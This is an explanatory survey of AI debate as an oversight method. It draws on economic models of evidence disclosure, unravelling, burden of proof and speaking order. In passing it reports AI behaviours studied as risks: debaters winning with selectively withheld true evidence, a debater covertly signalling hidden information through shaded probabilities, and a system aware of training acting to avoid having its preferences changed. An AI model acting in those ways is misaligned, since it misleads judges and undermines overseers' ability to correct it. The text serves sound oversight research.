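# Sequential disclosure by two debaters, and whether AI debate rewards honest argument

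## The AI debate proposal and the question of what debaters disclose

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue about a question before a judge who knows less than they do, the judge picks a winner, and the verdict decides the reward each system gets in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, worked out the idea at OpenAI. Training on human ratings stops working once a model's outputs get too complicated for people to rate. But a person who could never find the flaw in a plan may well recognise it when a rival system points to it. (Some researchers also use "debate" for groups of models that discuss a question and take a majority vote. As *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, that is a different method, with no judge in it.)

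In the basic game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge, a human in the original plan, reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, meaning one debater gains what the other loses, so they have no common interest.

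Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska, the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater sees nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. By design, neither lists Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer temperatures. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints too big to show anyone, and the hope is that the judge can infer which answer the whole tree supports from one path through it, picked by two strong opponents.

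The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They call the claim empirical, and it is still disputed. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that human judges' biases undermine it. A separate series of proofs, from the 2018 paper to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), establishes which questions debate can settle under idealised assumptions about the judge.

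### Rules the proposal leaves open

The phrase "AI debate" covers several games. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose what to argue for, and both may defend the same answer, so neither has to lie. In experiments, researchers usually assign the sides because they want to see whether a debater assigned the false answer can win. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) calls the version in which debaters choose their own position "open debate".

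The number of replies matters too. If the judge can rank any pair of destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one, because the second debater wins by naming a better place whenever one exists. Raising the passport problem takes a third statement, and answering it takes a fourth.

Debaters can take turns, with the second replying after seeing what the first said, or they can make their statements at the same time. The only experiment in the 2018 paper shows that this choice makes a difference. It used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a handful of pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing one pixel each, and could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them.

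The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the truthful side won 88.9% of the time, with 87.4% when it went first and 90.4% when it went second. In a harder version, where the liar did not have to name its false digit in advance, the truthful side won 67.4% of the time going first and 81.5% going second. Irving and colleagues explain that the second debater has the advantage in this game because, if the first debater has a winning plan, the second can ignore its opponent's moves and carry out that plan itself. The debaters were search programs that could test moves against the actual judge, not trained models, so the figures describe near-optimal play in a toy game. To cancel an advantage from speaking order, Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous statements or two debates with the order swapped. Simultaneous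 play is fair by construction, but they warn that it may be noisier and harder to learn.

### The same game in economics

Economists studied the setup of an uninformed judge and two informed, opposed parties long before anyone proposed it for AI. Gentzkow and Kamenica trace the belief that competition brings out information through a long tradition of legal and political thought, where it has been used to justify adversarial courts and a free press. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) directly connects the economics literature with the work on AI debate. In the paper's example, a politician wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage went along with higher or lower productivity, but has no time to study every case. Two economists with opposite agendas each submit four historical examples, which the politician checks. Every example is true,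 but both economists can always find four, so the politician learns nothing from the eight examples alone.

Such models mostly study verifiable evidence, meaning messages that a party can withhold but can send only if they are true. The MNIST pixels are evidence of this kind, and Irving and colleagues say debate needs some of it. Two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. The pixels also illustrate partial provability, where the available evidence may narrow down the truth without proving it. For example, a few pixels of ink can fit both a 5 and an 8.

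The sale of a used phone illustrates the remaining terms. The seller has a repair shop's report that rates the battery either good or poor, and can show it or hide it. Buyers value the phone at $200 with a good battery and $100 with a poor one, and the two are equally common. If sellers never show the report, the two situations pool, because the buyer sees the same thing in both, and the buyer offers the average, $150. If sellers show good reports and hide poor ones, the situations separate, because the buyer sees a report only when the battery is good.

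A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Pooling is not an equilibrium here, because a seller with a good report makes another $50 by opening the drawer. Separating is one, since a seller with a poor report gets $100 whether or not they open the drawer.

### Why silence can give everything away

With more than two grades, the same reasoning applies repeatedly, and economists call the result unravelling. Suppose the report grades phones from 1 to 4, each grade is equally common, and the phones are worth $100, $200, $300 and $400 respectively. Suppose at first that every seller keeps quiet.

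| Grades still silent | Buyer's offer to a silent seller | Who gains by showing the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | $250 | Grade 4, by $150 (grade 3 would gain $50) |
| 1, 2, 3 | $200 | Grade 3, by $100 |
| 1, 2 | $150 | Grade 2, by $50 |
| 1 | $100 | Nobody |

Each time a grade leaves the silent group, the buyer thinks less of those who remain, so the next grade leaves too. In the end, only grade 1 has any reason to stay silent. These steps don't have to happen one after another, because a buyer who can follow the reasoning treats silence as grade 1 from the start.

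Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made the point with a monopolist selling boxes of apples, whose statements about the contents can be vague but must be true. Buyers take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Grossman assumed no competitors and no repeat customers, to make the case for withholding information as strong as possible, and found that the seller still discloses fully.

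Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, has a tidy proof. Call the product's quality θ, the salesman's data x, and the true but possibly vague report r(x). The salesman always has the option of reporting x exactly. If he sends r(x) instead, the buyer's estimate of quality after that report must be at least as high:

E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x], for every x.

Averaged over all the data that might have occurred, both sides equal E[θ], the buyer's estimate before hearing anything. Since one side is never below the other and their averages are equal, the two cannot differ, except in cases of probability zero. So the report leaves out nothing that matters to the purchase. The proof depends on the buyer's estimates being right on average, given how salesmen actually behave, so it fails if the buyer is gullible.

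Milgrom also has to exclude an odd equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman never sends an informative one. He does this by requiring the buyer to act on any report that bears on the purchase. The alternative would be commitment, which means fixing a strategy in advance and being unable to depart from it, but Milgrom's buyer cannot do this.

### What unravelling needs

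In practice many sellers stay quiet. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, do not find this surprising, and list what the basic argument assumes:

- Quality runs along one clear scale.
- Sellers know their own quality fully, and buyers don't.
- Disclosure is free.
- Rival sellers do not play strategically against each other.
- Buyers will pay something for any improvement.
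- Buyers are all alike.
- Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.
- Everyone knows how common each level of quality is.

Milgrom's model also makes the demanding assumption that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. In effect, the statement "I have reported everything I know" has to be checkable too. Otherwise, a seller with a poor battery report can pretend the report doesn't exist.

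Several of these look shaky for a judge in an AI debate, including the conclusion from silence. In a simple laboratory disclosure game that Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders showed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of what they weren't told, at least without repeated feedback. Something similar happens in consultancy, an AI oversight setup in which one informed consultant argues to a judge with no opponent. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors with human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

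Limited attention can also prevent full disclosure. Milgrom considers a variant where the buyer can absorb only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The buyer is still not fooled on average, but no longer learns everything. Debates are short by design, so a debate judge is probably closer to this buyer's position than to that of a buyer who receives full disclosure.

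The assumption about rivals fails once there are two debaters. Dranove and Jin describe a model by Guo and Zhao of two competing sellers who pay to disclose. When the sellers move in sequence, the first discloses less than it would if both moved at once, while the second may disclose more or less, depending on the cost. The result doesn't transfer directly to debate, because debate is zero-sum and competing sellers can both lose from a price war. Still, it suggests that the order in which debaters disclose may matter.

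An opponent might also repair the damage by showing the judge whatever the other side withheld. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed, and is not generally sufficient when the decision maker is neither. The second finding seems bad for debate, which is held because the judge is ignorant. But Gentzkow and Kamenica also draw a more favorable result from the same work, that full revelation follows if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. In a zero-sum debate between one true answer and one false one, the debater defending the true answer seems to be such a party.

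### Honest and forthcoming

A debate protocol could reward a correct verdict, true statements, or forthcoming disclosure, and it can get one of these without the others. A debater is honest if it argues for the true answer with true statements. It is forthcoming if it reveals relevant information even when that does not help its own side. The phone seller who truthfully praises the unscratched screen but keeps a poor battery report in the drawer has said nothing false, but has not been forthcoming. Grossman counts saying nothing as a truthful disclosure, and observes that once sellers cannot lie, the only remaining issue is how much of the truth they tell.

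True evidence does not guarantee a correct verdict either. In the six-pixel MNIST game, the liar won about 11% of the time using only genuine pixels, most easily by passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the rules were responsible. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so the truthful side could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. A debater on the right side may also win with a bad argument that its opponent fails to catch, and a reward based on the verdict would be the same as for a good argument.

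Formal work on AI debate mostly aims for a correct verdict. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a protocol succeeds if, in every equilibrium, the debater that answers the questions gets almost all of them right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can report probabilities accurate enough to survive a challenge while shading each one slightly to signal something about an unrelated hidden fact. The debater keeps winning and the verdict stays correct, but the amount it reveals can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Unlike the phone seller, who reveals too little, this debater reveals too much, but in both cases neither the verdict nor the accuracy of each statement determines which true things the judge hears.

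A zero-sum reward does not by itself give a debater a reason to volunteer evidence against its own case. The 2018 proposal lets the judge punish misleading behaviour, but only when the other debater has exposed it. Damaging evidence is therefore disclosed only if the judge treats silence as suspicious, as in Grossman and Milgrom, or if the opponent holds the same evidence and gains by showing it.

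The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, treats this as an open research problem. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, AISI cites Milgrom's 1981 paper and asks how optimal information revelation interacts with debate protocols, and under what assumptions those protocols fail. In its own *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the Alignment Project puts the same question to applicants for a fund of over £15 million. AISI also notes a difference from most of the economics. A salesman's preferences stay fixed, while training can change an AI system's preferences in response to its earlier behavior, and a system that knows it is being trained may act to avoid the change.

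## Two debaters who hold the same evidence

The easiest case for debate is when both sides hold the same evidence, because each can supply what the other leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts found that if the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition reduces the judge's need to know the subject beforehand and to reason about why a party is keeping quiet.

In the used phone example, a repair report grades the phone from 1 to 4, and the phone is worth between $100 and $400. Suppose this time that the buyer is naive. Until someone shows the report, the buyer assumes the phone is average, offers $250, and doesn't wonder why the report is missing. A seller alone would show the report only if the grade is 3 or 4. If a rival who wants the offer to be as low as possible also has a copy, the rival will show it if the grade is 1 or 2. The buyer then sees the report whatever the grade is, and offers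 the right price without having to infer anything from silence.

The number of grades doesn't matter. Any wrong price is either too high or too low, so one party gains by correcting it and holds the document needed to do so. For the same reason, full revelation is the only equilibrium here, as Gentzkow and Kamenica note.

But the conditions are demanding. Both parties must have the report and be unable to forge it, and the report must settle the grade by itself. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021), which models two equally informed parties who can misreport at a cost, notes that a judge can rely on them when misreporting is prohibitively costly, but that in many situations it isn't. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the parties' interests are less sharply opposed, a judge generally needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

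In AI debate, the hardest of these conditions to meet is probably that the evidence settles the question. Few interesting questions have a single piece of evidence that proves the answer to a judge who knows little.

### A claim that stands until someone refutes it

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that the debaters need to be able to prove surprisingly little. Lipman (2002), in *Language and Economics*, illustrates the result with a judge who must set the damages that a defendant owes a plaintiff. Both parties know the true figure, which is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Whatever it is, the plaintiff wants a high award and the defendant a low one. The plaintiff has no evidence. The defendant can't prove the true figure, but for each false figure has a document that rules out only that figure.

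The judge has time for two messages. The judge learns little by taking both from the defendant, although that seems the obvious choice when the plaintiff has nothing to show and every reason to exaggerate. Two documents rule out only two figures, and Lipman finds that at least 998 of the 1,000 possibilities then stay pooled in any equilibrium.

Suppose instead that the plaintiff names a figure and the defendant replies. The judge awards that figure unless the defendant disproves it, in which case the judge awards the minimum of 1. If the true damage is 400 and the plaintiff says 700, the defendant produces the document that rules out 700, and the plaintiff gets 1. If the plaintiff says 400, the defendant has no document that disproves it, and the plaintiff gets 400. So the plaintiff does best by telling the truth, and one unsupported claim with one chance to reply helps the judge more than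 500 documents from the defendant alone.

The second debater, the defendant, discloses nothing useful in this equilibrium. The plaintiff tells the whole truth because the defendant could disclose its documents, so the judge never needs to see them.

Lipman and Seppi generalise this into a rule called "believe unless refuted". Each debater in turn makes a claim about the truth and presents a piece of evidence. The judge provisionally accepts the first adequately supported claim. If a later debater refutes it and adequately supports a different claim, the judge switches to the new one. Evidence refutes a claim if it could not exist if the claim were true. The judge's conclusion is the claim they accept at the end.

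The rule requires support because some false claims can't be refuted. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, give the example of piano playing. Someone who can play can prove it by playing a piece, but someone who can't play has no way to prove that, because a pianist could also produce random noises on purpose. If the judge believed an unsupported claim that someone can play, no evidence could overturn it. The judge therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever makes that claim.

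In symbols, let M(s) be the set of messages the debaters can send as evidence when the truth is s. Assume that no two possible truths come with exactly the same evidence. If M(s′) lies entirely inside M(s), then nobody can refute a false claim of s when the truth is s′. A debater who claims s must therefore show something from B(s), the part of M(s) that is unavailable under every such s′. For the pianist, B(s) contains the tune and leaves out the noise. Lipman and Seppi's condition on the evidence, which they call refutability, is then:

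if M(s) ⊄ M(s′), then B(s) ⊄ M(s′), for every s and every other possibility s′.

In words, if the truth s makes available some evidence that could not exist under s′, then at least one piece of that evidence must also satisfy the burden of proof for s. With that piece, a debater can refute s′ and establish s in its place in a single turn.

Suppose the truth is s, but the debate is heading for a false conclusion. Because the debaters' interests conflict, at least one of them would rather the judge concluded s, and the rules give every debater a turn. Any false claim standing at that debater's turn has met its burden of proof, so it can be refuted. By refutability, the debater has a piece of evidence that defeats the claim and supports s. Nobody can refute s afterwards, because it is true. The debater would therefore present this evidence, so the false conclusion is not an equilibrium.

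If the judge uses the rule, every equilibrium between the debaters leads to the truth, as long as for any two conclusions, some debater prefers the first and another prefers the second. The judge doesn't have to know what each debater wants.

Refutability is also easy to satisfy. Lipman shows that it holds when the truth consists of N separate facts and each debater can demonstrate any k of them, even when k = 1. It also holds when evidence can only set a lower limit. For example, documents may show that a firm earned at least $3 million but can't show that it earned no more. A debater who claims $3 million has to document that amount, and an opponent who knows of a fourth million can document it.

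The burden of proof might have helped against the liar in the MNIST game who passed off a 5 as an 8. If all the ink of a 5 also fits an 8, then revealing that ink can't disprove "this is an 8", which makes it like the claim to play the piano. A judge who followed Lipman and Seppi's rule would reject the claim until someone revealed ink in the stroke that an 8 has and a 5 lacks. The judge in the game was an image classifier that did not follow this rule.

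Debaters must be able to prove some of their claims. Ben-Porath and Lipman point out that if each debater's preferences over verdicts don't depend on the truth and no debater can present evidence, the debaters play the same game in every situation, so no procedure can make the verdict depend on the truth. They also list restrictions on the 1995 result: the debaters all have the same evidence, their preferences conflict, and for the most part they each send one message, in turn.

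A further restriction is that the judge has to follow the rule, and the debaters have to expect the judge to do so. A judge who decides independently what a debater's silence means may depart from the rule.

### A trial where both sides can call the same witnesses

D'Agostino and Seidmann (2021), in *The Order of Presentation in Trials*, study a judge of this more independent kind. In common law trials the prosecution presents its evidence first, and the usual explanation is the presumption of innocence. D'Agostino and Seidmann ask whether this order actually benefits the defendant and whether it helps the judge. Their model assumes partial provability, meaning that the two sides cannot always prove guilt or innocence directly. If they always could, unravelling would produce correct verdicts in either order.

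The model starts with a finite set S of states, the possible facts of the case. The defendant is guilty in some states and innocent in the others. A witness w is a set of states that includes the true one, so witnesses cannot lie. Calling a witness proves that the true state is in that set, and each witness rules out at least one state. The debaters can communicate only by calling witnesses, so neither can make the kind of unsupported claim that mattered so much in the damages case.

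The witness set W contains every witness available in the case. Chance picks a state s with probability p(s), then a witness set with probability π(W | s). The prosecutor and the defendant both learn s and W, and the judge learns neither. Then:

1. The first debater calls one or more witnesses from W.
2. The second debater, having heard them, calls any witnesses from W or passes.
3. The judge convicts or acquits, without knowing whether anyone has held a witness back.

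The defendant gets 1 for an acquittal and 0 for a conviction, and the prosecutor gets the reverse. The judge loses d by convicting an innocent defendant and 1 − d by acquitting a guilty one, where d is between 0 and 1. If the judge thinks the defendant is guilty with probability q, the expected loss is d(1 − q) from convicting and (1 − d)q from acquitting. The judge therefore convicts when q > d, so d is the standard of proof.

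D'Agostino and Seidmann look for equilibria in which nobody randomises and the judge's beliefs remain consistent with the evidence even after an unexpected move. They count a verdict as a miscarriage of justice if it differs from the one the judge would reach after hearing every witness in W. This standard is modest, because convicting an innocent person is not a miscarriage if the complete evidence points to guilt.

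Their Proposition 1 is that a separating equilibrium always exists, whoever speaks first. In it, the judge hears different evidence for each witness set and so commits no miscarriages. To see why, suppose that whenever the witnesses called match some complete witness set, the judge assumes nobody has held anything back. One of the debaters always wants the verdict that the full evidence supports, and can secure it by calling everyone in W. The opponent has no other witnesses to call and can't undo the testimony already given.

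By Proposition 1, bad equilibria are also impossible if no possible witness set lies inside another, so every equilibrium yields the correct verdicts. A debater facing a wrong verdict can call all the witnesses, and the judge then has to accept that the list is complete, because it can't be part of a longer one. But when one witness set lies inside another, the judge may refuse to accept that the shorter list is complete. An innocent defendant with one witness, for example, can look like a guilty defendant whose other witnesses nobody has called.

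### How an innocent defendant can lose

D'Agostino and Seidmann present their Example 1, which has three witnesses and four states, in general form. The probabilities used here are one choice that meets its conditions.

| State | Probability | Witnesses both sides can call |
|---|---|---|
| i1 (innocent) | 0.1 | w1 |
| i2 (innocent) | 0.3 | w1, w2 |
| i3 (innocent) | 0.3 | w2 |
| g (guilty) | 0.3 | w1, w2, w3 |

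Witness w1 rules out only i3, and w2 rules out only i1. Witness w3 proves guilt. The judge convicts when the probability of guilt is above d = 0.6.

If the judge can't tell i2 from g, the probability of guilt is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5, and the judge acquits. In g, the prosecutor would then call w3, which lets the judge tell the two apart. The same goes for i3 and g. But if the judge can't tell i1 from g, the probability of guilt is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75, and the judge convicts.

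In one equilibrium where the defendant speaks first, the defendant calls w1 in both i1 and g. In i1, w1 is the only witness, and in g the prosecutor adds nothing new, so the judge hears w1 alone in both states and convicts. In i2 the defendant calls w1 and w2, and in i3 the defendant calls w2. The judge acquits in both of these states.

No player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The guilty defendant could also call w2 to imitate the defendant in i2, but the prosecutor would then call w3. The innocent defendant in i1 has nobody else to call. The prosecutor in g is already winning, so calling w3 would gain nothing. When the judge hears only w1, the case is three times as likely to be g as i1, so convicting is more likely to be correct.

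The prosecutor therefore withholds conclusive proof of guilt in g, and this causes the judge to convict an innocent person in i1. If the prosecutor always called w3 when possible, the judge would know that w1 alone meant i1, and would acquit. Withholding w3 in g does not hurt the prosecutor, who wins there anyway, and it also wins i1, which the prosecutor should lose. The prosecutor's overall chance of a conviction rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and the judge's expected loss rises from zero to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

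In a second equilibrium with the same order of speaking, all the verdicts are correct. The judge acquits after hearing w1 alone, so in g the prosecutor calls w3, which is the only way to win. The judge therefore hears w1 alone only in i1, where the defendant is innocent. In both equilibria, the prosecutor expects the judge to interpret silence in a certain way, and the best response to that expectation makes the interpretation correct.

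If the prosecutor speaks first, they can no longer wait to find out whether they need w3. If they call only w1 in g, the defendant can add w2, and the evidence looks like i2. For the old trick to work, the judge would have to convict on w1 and w2 together, as well as on w1 alone.

That can't be an equilibrium. The judge acquits in i2 in every equilibrium, because any group of states that includes i2 has a probability of guilt of at most 0.5. If the judge convicts after hearing w1 alone and after hearing both w1 and w2, then the acquittal in i2 can only follow w2 alone. The prosecutor would have to open with w2 in i2, but would rather open with w1, because the judge then convicts whether or not the defendant adds w2. So when the prosecutor speaks first, they must call w3 in g, and the verdict is correct in all four states in every equilibrium.

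| Order and equilibrium | Does the judge hear w3 in g? | Verdict in i1 | Prosecutor's chance of a conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant first, prosecutor withholds | No | Convict | 0.4 |
| Defendant first, prosecutor discloses | Yes | Acquit | 0.3 |
| Prosecutor first, every equilibrium | Yes | Acquit | 0.3 |

The wrongful conviction depends on the numbers. With a standard of proof of 0.8, the judge would acquit on a 0.75 chance of guilt, so the prosecutor would have to call w3. The wrongful conviction also disappears if defendants like the one in i1 are common enough. With p(g) still at 0.3 and d at 0.6, this happens whenever p(i1) is above 0.2, provided p(i2) and p(i3) also stay above 0.2.

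A naive judge, who takes each witness literally and never asks who is missing, is safer here than a sophisticated one. After w1 alone, the naive judge rules out i3 and puts the probability of guilt at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. After w2 alone it is about 0.33, and after both it is 0.5. The judge acquits in each case, so the prosecutor calls w3 whenever it exists, and every verdict is right regardless of the order. This works because the debaters have opposed interests, as Milgrom and Roberts described. But it also depends on guilt being fairly unlikely to begin with. If p(g) were 0.7 and each innocent state had probability 0.1, the naive judge would convict after any combination of witnesses, including in all three innocent states. The separating equilibrium would still exist, but it requires a judge who draws conclusions from the absence of w3.

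### Why neither side can prefer to speak first

D'Agostino and Seidmann's Theorem 1 extends the example to all games of this type:

- Neither debater can prefer to speak first.
- A debater can prefer to speak second.
- The judge can prefer one order, but only when both debaters prefer to speak second.

"Prefer" has a strict meaning here because each speaking order may have several equilibria. A debater prefers to speak second if, before learning the facts of the case, they expect to do at least as well in every equilibrium where they speak second as in every equilibrium where they speak first, and strictly better in at least one comparison. Often neither order is preferred under this definition, but in Example 1 both debaters prefer to speak second. The prosecutor wins with probability 0.3 or 0.4 when speaking second and 0.3 when speaking first. The defendant wins with probability 0.7 when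 speaking second and 0.6 or 0.7 when speaking first.

The proof uses the lemma that if a debater wins certain cases in some equilibrium when speaking first, they also win all of those cases in some equilibrium when speaking second. Suppose a defendant who speaks first wins several cases because the judge hears the same witnesses in all of them. If the prosecutor instead speaks first and calls those witnesses, the defendant can call them again, so the judge hears the same witnesses as before. If the prosecutor opens with anything else, the defendant has a reply that still wins.

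Let F_max and F_min be a debater's best and worst equilibrium payoffs when speaking second, and L_max and L_min the same when speaking first. The lemma gives F_max ≥ L_max. It applies to the opponent too, and the opponent's best outcome is the debater's worst, so F_min ≥ L_min. Speaking second therefore improves both ends of the range or leaves them alone. To prefer speaking first, a debater would need L_min ≥ F_max. Putting these together:

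F_min ≥ L_min ≥ F_max ≥ L_max.

A minimum can't be larger than its own maximum, so all four must be equal, and the debater has nothing to prefer.

Both orders have a separating equilibrium, which is the best outcome for the judge. The order can matter to the judge only if one order always gives correct verdicts and the other sometimes doesn't. In that case, all the errors under the worse order favour the second debater. If some favoured the first debater, then by the lemma they would also occur with that debater speaking second, so the better order would have errors too.

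Common law order helps the judge in Example 1, but this doesn't make it the best order in general. When the judge prefers a particular order, it may be the one in which the prosecution goes second.

In the model, letting the defendant choose the order after seeing the evidence can't improve on the defendant always speaking second. Italian criminal procedure lets defendants suggest the order in this way. The innocent defendant in i1 would like the prosecutor to start, but in one equilibrium the defendant always speaks first, because the judge responds to any other choice by convicting unless the witnesses alone justify an acquittal. Witness w1 does not, since w1 is also available in g, so the innocent defendant is again wrongly convicted. D'Agostino and Seidmann prove that every outcome possible under either fixed order remains possible when the defendant chooses, and that the judge can't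 prefer giving the defendant this choice to either fixed order.

### What makes the second debater speak

When both debaters hold the same evidence, the second reveals whatever they need to avoid losing, and may stay silent when they are already winning. If the judge would acquit without w3, the prosecutor calls w3. If the judge would convict without it, a reward based on the verdict gives the prosecutor no reason to call w3 or to hide it, even though disclosure would matter a great deal to a different defendant whom the judge can't tell apart from this one.

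Making the prosecutor go first solves this in Example 1 by removing the chance to wait and see. So does changing how the judge interprets silence. Under "believe unless refuted", a claim of guilt would need w3, because every other combination of witnesses is also available to some innocent defendant. A judge who followed that rule would acquit on w1 alone, so the prosecutor would have to disclose whether they went first or second.

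This is why Lipman and Seppi can guarantee the truth in every equilibrium, while D'Agostino and Seidmann can guarantee only that a good equilibrium exists. Lipman and Seppi fix the judge's rule and ask what the debaters will do. In D'Agostino and Seidmann's model, the judge responds to the debaters' strategies, and some of those strategies give the judge good reason to be suspicious of silence.

In the bad equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The defendant in i1 has no more witnesses to call. The prosecutor would win fewer cases by disclosing consistently. A judge who started acquitting on w1 alone would be wrong three times out of four, at least until the prosecutor noticed and started calling w3. The judge could escape the equilibrium by announcing the new rule in advance, but only if the prosecutor believed the judge would stick to it.

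The theory also gives no convincing reason to expect the good equilibrium. Economists often discard equilibria by considering what others would infer about someone who made an unexpected move. D'Agostino and Seidmann explain that this fails here because each side wants the same verdict in every case, so a surprising move doesn't reveal a special motive. A different refinement, from Hart, Kremer and Perry, assumes that debaters lean towards the truth, and it does select the separating equilibrium. But in the version it selects, the losing side presents all the evidence against itself, which D'Agostino and Seidmann consider particularly implausible in a trial.

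Two copies of one AI model may be a natural example of debaters with shared evidence, if both see the same material. D'Agostino and Seidmann find that when debaters hold different evidence, a debater may prefer to speak first, and requiring the two sides to share their evidence can leave the judge worse off.

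## Debaters who may know different things or make false statements

Unravelling can stop partway if a debater might have no evidence, because a debater with unfavourable evidence can then pass for one who has none.

Take the phone whose repair report grades it from 1 to 4, for a value of $100 to $400. Suppose that only half of sellers have a report, and that a seller without one can't prove it. Sellers with a grade of 3 or 4 show the report. The buyer's offer to a silent seller then averages over sellers with no report, whose phones are worth $250 on average, and sellers hiding a 1 or a 2:

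(0.5 × $250 + 0.125 × $100 + 0.125 × $200) / 0.75 ≈ $217.

A grade 2 phone is worth $200, so its seller does better by keeping quiet, and the unravelling stops there. If 90% of sellers have a report, a seller who keeps quiet gets only about $146, so sellers of grade 2 phones disclose their reports and only sellers of grade 1 phones hide them. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) prove in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that, in general, a party discloses more when it is more likely to be informed, because the judge then thinks worse of its silence.

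### What to infer when both debaters are silent

Shin's *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (1994) studies an arbitrator who decides how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. Both parties can submit only true evidence, but neither can prove how much it knows, so unravelling fails. Shin found equilibria in which the arbitrator follows a simple rule, and worked out how that rule should change as the parties become better or worse informed. The weight the arbitrator gives each side's evidence acts as a burden of proof.

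For example, suppose the phone's battery is equally likely to be good or poor. The seller wants the judge to think it is good, and a rival wants the judge to think it is poor. The seller has the repair report with probability p, and the rival has it with probability q. Each shows the report if it helps their case and hides it otherwise.

If the battery is good, the rival never speaks, so both are silent whenever the seller lacks the report, which has probability 1 − p. If the battery is poor, both are silent with probability 1 − q. By Bayes' rule:

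P(good | both silent) = (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + (1 − q)).

| Chance the seller has the report | Chance the rival has the report | Probability that a battery is good after both stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (no rival) | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.83 |

If the seller and the rival are equally likely to have the report, their silences cancel out and the judge is back at even odds. Otherwise, their silence counts against whoever was more likely to have it. It makes no difference whether they tend to have the report at the same time, because only one of them would ever want to show it.

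To use the formula, the judge needs a reasonable estimate of p and q. In the fourth row, a judge who wrongly thinks the debaters are equally well informed would stay at 50%, when the right answer is 17%. This could be a serious problem in AI debate, where the judge may have little idea what the debaters have been able to find out.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, uses the burden of proof to defend adversarial procedures over inquisitorial ones, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. Shin proves that hearing the two parties is strictly better even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can learn something from a contest that looks inconclusive.

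The phone example illustrates the argument roughly. Suppose an inspector finds the report 70% of the time and otherwise guesses, and so is wrong about 15% of batteries. Now suppose a judge hears a seller who has the report 90% of the time and a rival who has it 50% of the time, which also averages 70%. Both are silent in 30% of cases, but the judge can now hold the silence against the seller. Ruling that the battery is poor is a mistake only if the battery is good and the seller lacks the report, which happens in 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of cases.

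In this simplified version, the advantage disappears if both parties have the report 70% of the time, because their silences cancel out and the error rate is 15% again. Shin (1996), in a working paper with the same title, traces the advantage to increasing returns, where each improvement in a party's information helps more than the last. The phone example has this property too. If the rival has the report 70% of the time, raising the seller's chance from 50% to 70% leaves the error rate at 15%, but raising it from 70% to 90% cuts the rate to 5%.

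### Why a debater may want to speak first

When both debaters hold the same evidence, neither can prefer to speak first. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2017), in *The First and Last Word in Debates*, find three reasons why a debater can prefer to speak first when the two hold different evidence. In their model, the first debater must present some evidence or lose, while the second may pass.

This burden of proof is one of the reasons. Suppose a defendant has the same witness in a guilty case and an innocent one, while the prosecutor has a different witness in each. A defendant who speaks first can call the same witness in both cases. If the prosecutor then passes, the judge can't tell the cases apart and may acquit in both. A prosecutor who speaks first has to call a witness, and the judge can tell from that witness which case it is. The guilty defendant therefore gains from speaking first, but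 only because the rules don't let the prosecutor open by passing.

A debater may also speak first to stop the opponent from proving that the opponent has a piece of evidence. Suppose the prosecutor would have a copy of a letter only if the defendant were guilty. A prosecutor who produces the letter proves guilt. But if the defendant produces it first, the prosecutor can only point to a letter the judge has already seen, so the judge can't tell whether the prosecutor ever had a copy.

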